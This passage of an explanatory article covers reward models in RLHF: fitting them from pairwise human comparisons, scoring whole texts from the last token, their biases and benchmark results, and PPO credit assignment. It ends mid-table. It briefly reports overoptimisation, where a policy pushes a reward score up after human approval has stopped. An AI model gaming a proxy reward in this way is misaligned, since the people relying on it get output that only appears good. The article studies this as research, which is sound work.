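# Reward models as stand-ins for human judges: how they score whole texts, what they cost and how faithful they are

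## What is a reward model, and how does it learn from human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a finished response and predicts, as a single number, how much human labellers would like the response. Labellers are paid to judge text, mostly by reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers fit the reward model to many thousands of these comparisons, then use it to score text that nobody will read. Most of that text comes from a language model in training, and the whole technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

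In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt. The training algorithm then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. A training run can contain millions of attempts, and each one needs a reward. In a video game, the score provides it, but there is no formula for scoring a summary or a piece of advice. A person can judge these, but not millions of times, so a reward model stands in for the human judge.

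### From video clips to text

The argument that reward models save human time goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or any other built-in reward. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch. So contractors compared pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened, taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. A reward model was fitted to their choices, updated as more came in, and used to supply the reward for all the behavior that nobody watched.

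On the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons for a training run of 50 million timesteps. Each comparison covered two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw about 275,000 timesteps, or about 0.55% of the play. Christiano and colleagues reported that people saw under 1% across their experiments, and that this cut human input by a factor of roughly 1,000. At that level of human input, the computing already cost about as much as the labelling.

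The results were good on the robots and less consistent on the games. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In the game Qbert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Human comparisons also worked for a task that had no existing reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

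In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four responses, which yielded more information for the time spent reading each prompt. The style tasks needed only 5,000 such choices and summarisation took up to 60,000, while the model being trained made 2 million attempts in each case. Labellers preferred the restyled continuations to those of the original model 86% of the time. They also liked the summaries, but these were mostly whole sentences copied from the article. Labellers may have favoured copying because it gave them a quick way to check accuracy.

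A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models, 64,832 comparisons and much closer supervision of the labellers. Labellers preferred the summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

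### The three steps, and other uses

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the same procedure over to instructions of every kind, and the result was OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The procedure starts from a language model that already does the task passably, and has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, and labellers choose between them.
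2. Fit the reward model. It begins as a copy of a language model, with a new last layer that puts out a single number in place of the next word. Training adjusts it until its scores predict the labellers' choices.
3. Train the policy. The policy writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) pushes the policy towards higher scores, less a charge for drifting too far from where it began.

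Developers can then repeat the process with responses from the improved policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of response it wasn't trained on. Meta therefore collected new comparisons in weekly batches, over 1.4 million in all.

The charge for drifting is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty included, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

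$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalized. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. If training has made a response 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.03$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, the penalty for that response is about 0.14.

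Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are worth something. (Push too far past that region and the score goes on rising after human approval has stopped, which is known as overoptimisation.) The ideal solution to the penalised problem has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues write down:

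$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, if one response scores $\beta$ higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.03$, even small gaps in score would change the relative probabilities a great deal. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, and theirs stopped well short.

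A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on general-purpose reward models, lists this reranking alongside policy training as a main application. Meta used it to make training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the responses it kept. Meta then used direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons themselves, instead of running PPO against the reward model, because it found that this took less computing and worked better.

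Meta also used the Llama 3 reward model to filter training data, counting examples in the top quarter of scores as high quality. It prompted a Llama model to grade the same examples. The two filters often gave different results, and Meta kept any example that either one rated as high quality.

Researchers also use reward models to rank other models. The *Llama 2* team compared candidate versions by reward-model score and used human evaluation only for the major ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose between training checkpoints by reward-model score too. Two of them also competed to find the best introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts. Each searched for an hour, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

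### From choices to scores

Labellers supply only choices between responses, yet the reward model has to return a number for a single response. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

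The derivation from here follows Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$, called the logistic or sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

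Now let a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ produce the scores. For a comparison in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the network's scores imply a probability for that verdict, namely $\sigma$ of the difference. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make all the recorded verdicts, taken together, as probable as possible. The probabilities of separate verdicts multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise, so each comparison contributes a loss of

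$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score.

If two responses currently score 1.3 and 0.2, the difference is 1.1. Since $\sigma(1.1)$ is 0.75, the reward model in effect predicts that a labeller would choose the first response three times out of four. The loss is $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$ if the labeller did choose it, and $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$ if the labeller chose the other one.

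Each verdict changes the gap between the two scores with a force set by the slope of the loss, which is one minus the probability the model gave to that verdict. If the model gives one text a 75% chance of being preferred, a verdict for that text widens the gap with a force of 0.25, and a verdict against it narrows the gap with a force of 0.75. If labellers split three to one on pairs like this, the three smaller forces balance the larger one, and the gap settles at 1.1. Yes-or-no choices can therefore determine the size of a score difference as well as its sign. Few datasets have four labellers on every pair, so the balancing has to happen across many similar pairs.

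When the model is very confident and the labeller disagrees, the loss is roughly the gap between the two scores, so one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair can have a large effect on training. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any verdict at or above 0.05 and caps the loss at about 3, whereas the standard loss for language models has no cap.

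### What the number means

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.3 and 100.2, which still differ by 1.1, so the probability and the loss don't change. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing on its own. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out, as *From Approximation to Emergence* states in a formal proposition. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer to a tax question is than another, but not whether a good tax answer should score higher than a middling poem.

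Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their labellers wrote.

Some uses of reward models, such as keeping the top quarter of a mixed dataset, require comparing scores across prompts. The loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, but in practice scores seem roughly comparable across prompts too. For *Llama 2*, Meta had three annotators rate responses on a 7-point scale and found the reward model's scores well calibrated against the ratings, even though it had trained only on pairs. A plausible reason is that one network scores every prompt with the same weights, so it can't easily learn a separate offset for each.

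### Why people compare instead of rating

The early teams asked labellers for comparisons rather than ratings mainly because people rate inconsistently. Ratings would have given the reward scale a fixed zero point and let the model learn scores directly, without using the probability that one text is preferred to another. But Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in tests on synthetic tasks. Meta chose comparisons for *Llama 2* because a simple choice between two responses let it cover a wider variety of prompts.

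Christiano and colleagues also tested the fitting without human judges, by training one set of reward models on simulated comparisons and another on the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so much in scale. Neither method was consistently better on Atari.

Ratings did better in later studies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset with both ratings and preferences for the same responses. The best reward model of each type scored about the same on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (92.7 and 93.0), and a model that used both kinds of data reached 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports training a pool of base models on the same two sets of labels. Ratings produced much better reward models there, though the gap was much smaller when the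 base model was strong. The comparison is slightly uneven because the preference set leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Still, careful ratings can clearly train a good reward model. Comparisons remain common, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit naturally with probability models of choice.

### Rankings, ties and strength of preference

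A labeller who reads a prompt and two responses produces only one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons for the reading effort by having labellers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Their 33,000 training prompts would therefore have yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

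Those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones) within a single pass through the data, because the same response could appear in as many as $K-1$ separate updates. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses into a single contribution. The network then processed each response only once, so nine responses took nine forward passes instead of 36, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

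A reward model can also be trained on whole rankings. Lambert describes a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. The best-of-four choices that Ziegler's labellers made correspond to the first step of such a series.

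A simple choice between two texts also leaves out how strongly the labeller preferred one. Meta's labellers for *Llama 2* therefore marked each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the labeller on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, close to the 50% expected by chance. The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats all pairs alike, however large the gap in quality, which *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) identifies as a limitation.

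Meta's answer was a margin, an amount $m$ that the loss subtracts from the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin increases with the strength of the stated preference. In the worked example, a margin of 1 would shrink the effective difference from 1.1 to 0.1 and raise the loss on a correct prediction from 0.29 to 0.64, so training would keep widening the gap. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mostly on pairs that were easy to separate. Meta dropped it a year later, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the improvement had diminished as the data grew. The team still used strength of preference to filter out closer pairs, training only on those marked "better" or "significantly better".

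*HelpSteer2-Preference* scales the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as counting pairs with strong preferences several times. The scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for the plain loss, and also beat the margin version. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor dataset, keeps the scaled loss. Lambert thinks none of these modifications has become a single best practice, which is not very surprising given that the difference is about a point on a benchmark.

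Ties are simple to include in training. Christiano and colleagues let people declare two clips equally good and counted this as half a vote for each, which moves their scores closer together. They discarded a pair only when the person could not compare the clips.

No scheme of this kind records the labeller's reasons. One labeller may prefer a response for its accuracy and another for its friendly tone, but the recorded choice is the same. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic flaw, since the reward model can only learn which qualities mattered from patterns across many similar examples. It will learn bad reasons along with good ones. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

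### Is Bradley-Terry the right model?

Bradley-Terry suits tournaments, where a modest number of players meet repeatedly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that reward modelling is quite different. In one public arena for chatbots, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate score for every response, so the network has to apply what it learned from one text to similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that this works under certain smoothness conditions, with the estimated score differences approaching the true ones as data accumulate.

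They then question whether the Bradley-Terry form is necessary. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, so the exact probabilities don't matter. Their alternative splits each comparison into two separate examples, one response labeled a winner and the other a loser. An off-the-shelf classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and that one response, and its log-odds of "winner" serve as the reward.

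The comparison between Bradley-Terry models and classifiers used more than 12,000 training runs. These covered six base language models, two public datasets (one about helpfulness, one about harmlessness), between 5,000 and 40,000 annotations, and label error rates from 5% to 38%. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, with errors added deliberately. Each new reward model chose what it rated the best of 500 responses, and the simulated annotator scored that choice. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

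Real labels are probably noisier than that threshold. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% if each labeller errs independently at the same rate. This estimate is crude, since mistakes cluster on close comparisons, but it favours the classifiers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the reward models in these runs were small networks or decision trees working from a fixed numerical summary of each text, whereas the big laboratories retrain an entire language model. Second, getting the order right is enough for best-of-N but not for training with a KL penalty. The score appears in an exponent in the formula for the ideal policy, so stretching the gaps between scores changes the policy even when the order stays the same. The runs did not test this, because training a separate policy for each of 12,000 set-ups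 would have taken far too much computation.

Sun and colleagues also had their simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, and the resulting reward models were substantially better. The gain was largest when the two responses to a single prompt were very similar, as randomly sampled pairs tend to be. Comparisons across prompts would also fix the offsets between prompts' scores, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether people can sensibly judge a poem against an answer about tax. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs that share a prompt, as the most common way to train a reward model.

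## How does a reward model give one score to a whole text?

A reward model processes the prompt and response as one sequence and computes a single score at the end. Until that scoring step, the computation is the same as in an ordinary language model.

### From text to number

Software joins the prompt to the response, adds an end marker, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. For example, the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. A token's vector after the last layer is called its hidden state.

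A language model uses hidden states to predict the next token. In a reward model, the hidden state of the last token goes to a linear layer instead, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = w \cdot h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last of the $T$ tokens, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant that sets the scores' arbitrary zero point. If the hidden state were $(0.5, -1, 2)$, the weights $(0.4, 0.3, 0.7)$ and the constant zero, the score would be $0.2 - 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.3$. Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained. The linear layer therefore holds less than a millionth of that model's parameters. Nearly all the computation behind the score happens in the layers below it, which the comparison loss adjusts at the same time.

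The score comes from the last token, usually an end marker, because only that token can draw on the whole text. Reward models start out as language models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so no token can draw on later ones. In a 200-token response, the hidden state at the fifth token reflects only the prompt and the first five tokens of the response. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF book, describes scoring from the last token as the default design.

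### Why an unfinished text has no meaningful score

A programmer can also apply the linear layer to earlier tokens. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this for a summary ending in "leave me alone?" in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the Reddit summarisation work. The first few tokens gave values between about −4.5 and −7. The last three words and the question mark gave −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24. The end marker gave 0.65, which was the summary's actual score.

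The training loss applies only to the value at the end marker, so nothing in training ties the earlier values to quality. Those earlier values were almost always negative, whichever policy and reward model the team examined, so they don't show that a particular summary opens weakly and finishes strongly.

The same problem affects a response that stops halfway. Developers usually cap the length of responses to save computing, and Lambert warns that regular cut-offs lead to unpredictable scores. In these cases, developers usually ignore the reward model and assign a fixed penalty. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues describe a penalty of −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large negative number such as −10. A penalty of −1 can be too small, because finished texts can score lower than that. One of the reward models in the reproduction gave a human-written summary −1.66, so a cut-off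 text with a penalty of −1 would have ranked above it.

Christiano and colleagues' reward model for games and robots worked differently. It gave a value to every moment of a video clip, and the clip's score was the sum:

$$R(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the program observed at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. People compared whole clips, but fitting the sum to their choices gave each moment its own value, which could serve as the reward at that timestep. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues write that the reward model for Reddit summaries "only gives rewards for entire summaries, and not at intermediate time steps". The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

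### What one number can hold

Scoring the whole text suits qualities that no single sentence has. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes. Coverage, which can only be judged over a complete summary, correlated strongly with the rating for overall quality. A conclusion may also be good on its own but contradict the opening, and adding up separate sentence scores would miss the contradiction. The last token's hidden state can combine information from the opening and the conclusion.

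However, a single number puts very different faults on the same scale. In one example from the same paper, the writer of the post was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which the post doesn't quite say. The second accurately mentioned her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second. A reward model that predicted this split exactly would score the two summaries 0.29 apart, but the scores wouldn't show that the first misstates the post and the second leaves out most of it.

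The score doesn't show where a fault is. A long report might score badly because of one invented figure in the ninth paragraph, or because it is dull throughout. This also matters for training, because a single score for a whole attempt credits every step equally, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

### Four models that are easy to confuse

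Some related models produce values partway through a text. They usually have the same architecture as a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer, and people often mix up the names. The table follows Lambert's comparison.

| Model | What it predicts | Where in the text | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | How much labellers would like the response | Once, at the last token | Comparisons between responses to the same prompt |
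| Outcome reward model | The probability that the final answer is correct | At every token | Right or wrong, for each response's final answer |
| Process reward model | Whether a step is correct | At the end of each step | Correct, neutral or incorrect, for each step |
| Value function | The average reward still to come | At every token | Rewards earned by the policy's own responses |

Outcome reward models are mostly for problems with checkable answers. Lambert traces them to the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained on school mathematics in 2021. In the version that Lambert treats as standard, every token of a solution gets the same label, $z$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $p_t$ is the probability of a right answer that the model predicts at token $t$, the loss is

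$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z \log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

During training, a faulty step counts as correct if the solution still reaches the right answer. The prediction at any token is a forecast of whether the solution will end correctly, and is weak evidence of whether the latest step is sound.

A process reward model requires a person or an automated system to label each step of a solution separately. The label covers only whether that step is correct, and a correct step may not bring the solution any closer to an answer.

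A value function estimates the average reward still to come, given the text so far:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response up to token $t$, and $G_t$ is the total reward from that point on. Because the reward model scores only the complete response, $V$ is the expected final score minus the expected KL penalty for the rest of the response.

An outcome reward model works much like a value function, because the chance of a right answer is also an average over possible endings. They differ mainly in their training data. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, whereas a value function keeps learning from the current policy's responses, so its predictions change as the policy changes.

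Developers often start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which makes the two even easier to confuse. At first, the copy gives the same uninformative negative values in the middle of a text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to predict the final reward at every token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues say that it ends up acting, in effect, like a reward model for each token.

Some papers use the term "outcome reward model" for a model trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Lambert classes such a model as a standard reward model because it learns from comparisons and gives one score per response.

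### Does the score depend on the whole text?

The last token can draw on everything before it, but training may not make it do so. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by altering summaries in specific ways and checking which version their reward models scored higher.

One test reversed people's roles in summaries, a change like turning "she left him" into "he left her". The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was sensitive to who did what. In another test, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

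Despite the similar rates, the reward model seems to have rejected mostly different edits from the ones that people rejected. In one story about a smashed phone, for instance, a labeller changed "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64. The paper's appendix gives slightly different rates for this test, 83.7% for the reward model and 85.6% for people, and reports that the two agreed on 76.7% of pairs, excluding those where the person was unsure. Two judges with these rates would agree almost as often, about 74% of the time, if their errors were unrelated.

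Sentence order was a harder test. The team took the first three sentences of a post as a summary and shuffled them, and the reward model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time. Both versions contain the same sentences, so a model that scored each sentence separately and added up the results would have given both the same total. The reward model therefore used relations between sentences, although it got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

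The models also had some odd blind spots:

- **Repetition.** The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. The smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, managed 84.6%.
- **A stock ending.** The team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller model scored the original higher only 34.3% of the time, against 74.5% for the larger one. About two thirds of the dataset concerned relationships or relationship advice, where such a question would often fit, so the smaller model had probably learned to like the phrase wherever it appeared.

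#### How much the opening reveals

A reward model can also do well on standard tests when trained on only the beginnings of texts. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the responses in four comparison datasets, trained reward models on the rest, and tested them on RewardBench. For one dataset, training on the first half of each response gave 75.9% accuracy, the same as training on full responses. For two others, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and for the fourth it rose from 66.0% to 72.2%. One of the four datasets consisted of human-written responses, so the result isn't limited to machine-written text. Keeping only the first quarter reduced accuracy for all four datasets, by between 3 and 10 points.

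If the opening usually reveals which response people chose, training does little to make a reward model use the rest. But the models tested were small, with 2 billion parameters, and their overall scores combine large changes in opposite directions. On the first dataset, keeping only the first 40% of each response raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 70% to 81% and lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. The likely reason for the gain in reasoning is that many of RewardBench's reasoning pairs can be told apart by style, without following the argument to the end. Leaving the conclusions out of the training examples is unlikely to have made the model better at checking arguments.

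A few irrelevant words at the start of a response can also change its score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity to the start of responses. They trained one reward model on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, using upvotes to decide which answers counted as better. It favoured a response beginning "I am a woman." over the same response without those words 98.8% of the time.

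That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because when two texts are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score decides every comparison. The effect on accuracy is a better measure, and it was still large. The model normally picked the better answer 79% of the time, but adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer cut this by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." cut it by 15.

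The bias probably came from the comparison data. Before training, the underlying language models differed in which of these statements they favoured, but after training on the Reddit data they favoured similar ones. On a dataset of machine-written responses, the reward models tended to favour having no statement. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect on accuracy by adding copies of each comparison with randomly chosen statements and the original verdict, with little loss of overall performance. But their reward models read both responses together, so a standard reward model, which scores each response alone, might be more or less susceptible.

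### Longer texts

Reddit summaries are a few dozen tokens long. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. For questions, chat, writing and answers based on retrieved documents, a model had to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. For mathematics, it had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one.

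A standard reward model with only 3 billion parameters came first with 74.9%, just ahead of two general models used as AI judges, GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%). The AI judges tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The judges were already clearly better at mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and most standard reward models scored around 70%. But the judges did much worse when they had to score each response separately, with GPT-4.1 falling from 74.6% to 53.1%, because they often gave several responses the same grade. Ties are very rare with standard reward models because their linear layer can output any number.

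The paper's results give only weak support for its conclusion that reward models lag significantly on long texts. The 16 standard reward models in its main results averaged 70.2%, by my calculation from the published scores. The same models averaged 71.7% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark that also mostly uses four responses per question. This comparison shows no large drop on long texts, though it doesn't isolate the effect of length because the questions differ.

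The labels also may not reflect what human readers would prefer. Outside mathematics, they came from AI judges. GPT-4o graded the responses against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the results. When GPT-4o only had to pick the best of the four responses, it matched these labels just 47% to 60% of the time.

#### Where the error is

A second experiment from the same team measured the effect of an error's position more directly. They generated responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two versions of each, for a total of 7,200 pairs. One version contained a planted false statement or harmful phrase, and the other had a true or harmless equivalent in the same place. A reward model that weighed the whole text evenly would do equally well wherever the planted passage appeared.

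In one experiment, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters was fairly steady in accuracy across response lengths, but more accurate when the error came near the end. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and was least accurate on errors in the middle. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show whether all standard reward models are better at judging errors near the end. If they are, they are less likely to penalize a false claim in the opening of a long report than the same claim in its conclusion.

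Huang, He and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to focus on the later part of their input because the prompt comes first and is the same for both responses. This explanation seems doubtful for responses thousands of tokens long, where even the opening of the response comes after the prompt. It also fits poorly with Qi and colleagues' finding that the first half of a response contains most of the useful signal. Another possibility is that information from early tokens fades before it reaches the last one, though the experiment doesn't test this.

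Training on long examples doesn't seem essential for scoring long texts. Researchers divided 30,000 comparisons into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Standard models performed about equally well on long texts whichever group they were trained on, but models that write their verdicts as text did better after training on longer examples.

#### Long prompts

A short response can also be hard to judge if the material behind it is long. A summary of a contract may look fine but get clause 40 wrong, so the reward model needs the whole contract in its input. Early systems could take only short inputs. Stiennon and colleagues discarded Reddit posts of more than 512 tokens, and the pipeline that Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced shortens an overlong post by dropping its last paragraph, which then can't affect the score. In their example, this cuts a post from 519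 tokens to 449.

*LongRM* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, Long-RewardBench. Each test gives the model a question and a long context, and the model must either choose the better of two responses or rank three or four, with an explanation. The paper reports accuracy by context length for questions about a single document and for long synthetic reasoning problems. It focuses on generative reward models, which write out an assessment, so its results don't directly measure how accurate a single score read from the last token remains over a long context.

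## How does one score for a whole text teach a policy which words to write?

A reward model returns one number for a finished response, but the policy generates the response one token at a time, and a 300-word response is about 400 tokens long. Training has to convert that number into an adjustment for every token. This is the credit assignment problem, which is much older than language models. Someone who loses a chess game after 60 moves faces it too, because the result doesn't show which move was the mistake.

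For a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the basic training rule moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient (the part after $A_t$) is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely given the text before it. $A_t$ is the credit for that token, usually called its advantage. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context, and negative credit makes it less likely.

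The simplest option is to credit every token with the full score. This is crude, but it works on average. A pointless phrase in a good response gets credit it doesn't deserve, but the same phrase also appears in bad responses. With enough samples the undeserved credit cancels out, though this can take a very large number of them.

Subtracting a baseline, meaning the score that the policy could have expected anyway, reduces the noise. Shen and colleagues use a short identity to show why this doesn't bias the training. For any fixed context,

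$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so adding the same amount to the credit of each has no effect on average. Training algorithms differ mainly in which baseline they subtract from the credit, and in whether it changes from token to token.

### How PPO divides the score

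PPO, the usual algorithm in early RLHF, starts by attaching a reward to each token. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, write the sequence out as

$$[-\mathrm{KL}_1,\; -\mathrm{KL}_2,\; \dots,\; R-\mathrm{KL}_n]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, which only the last token receives. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is token $t$'s share of the KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so these shares add up to the penalty on the whole response. At $\beta = 0.03$, a token that training has made twice as likely receives a penalty of about 0.02.

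Every token therefore has its own reward for staying close to the starting model, but only the last one has a reward for quality. The value function, which predicts the final score from the text so far, fills the gap. PPO credits each token with its own reward plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response up to token $t$. After the last token, no reward remains, so $V$ is zero and the actual score takes its place.

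This example uses a four-word response and ignores the KL penalty. The value function's predictions before each word are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the final score is 0.8.

| Word | Expected score before it | Score after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 (expected) | +0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 (expected) | −0.2 |
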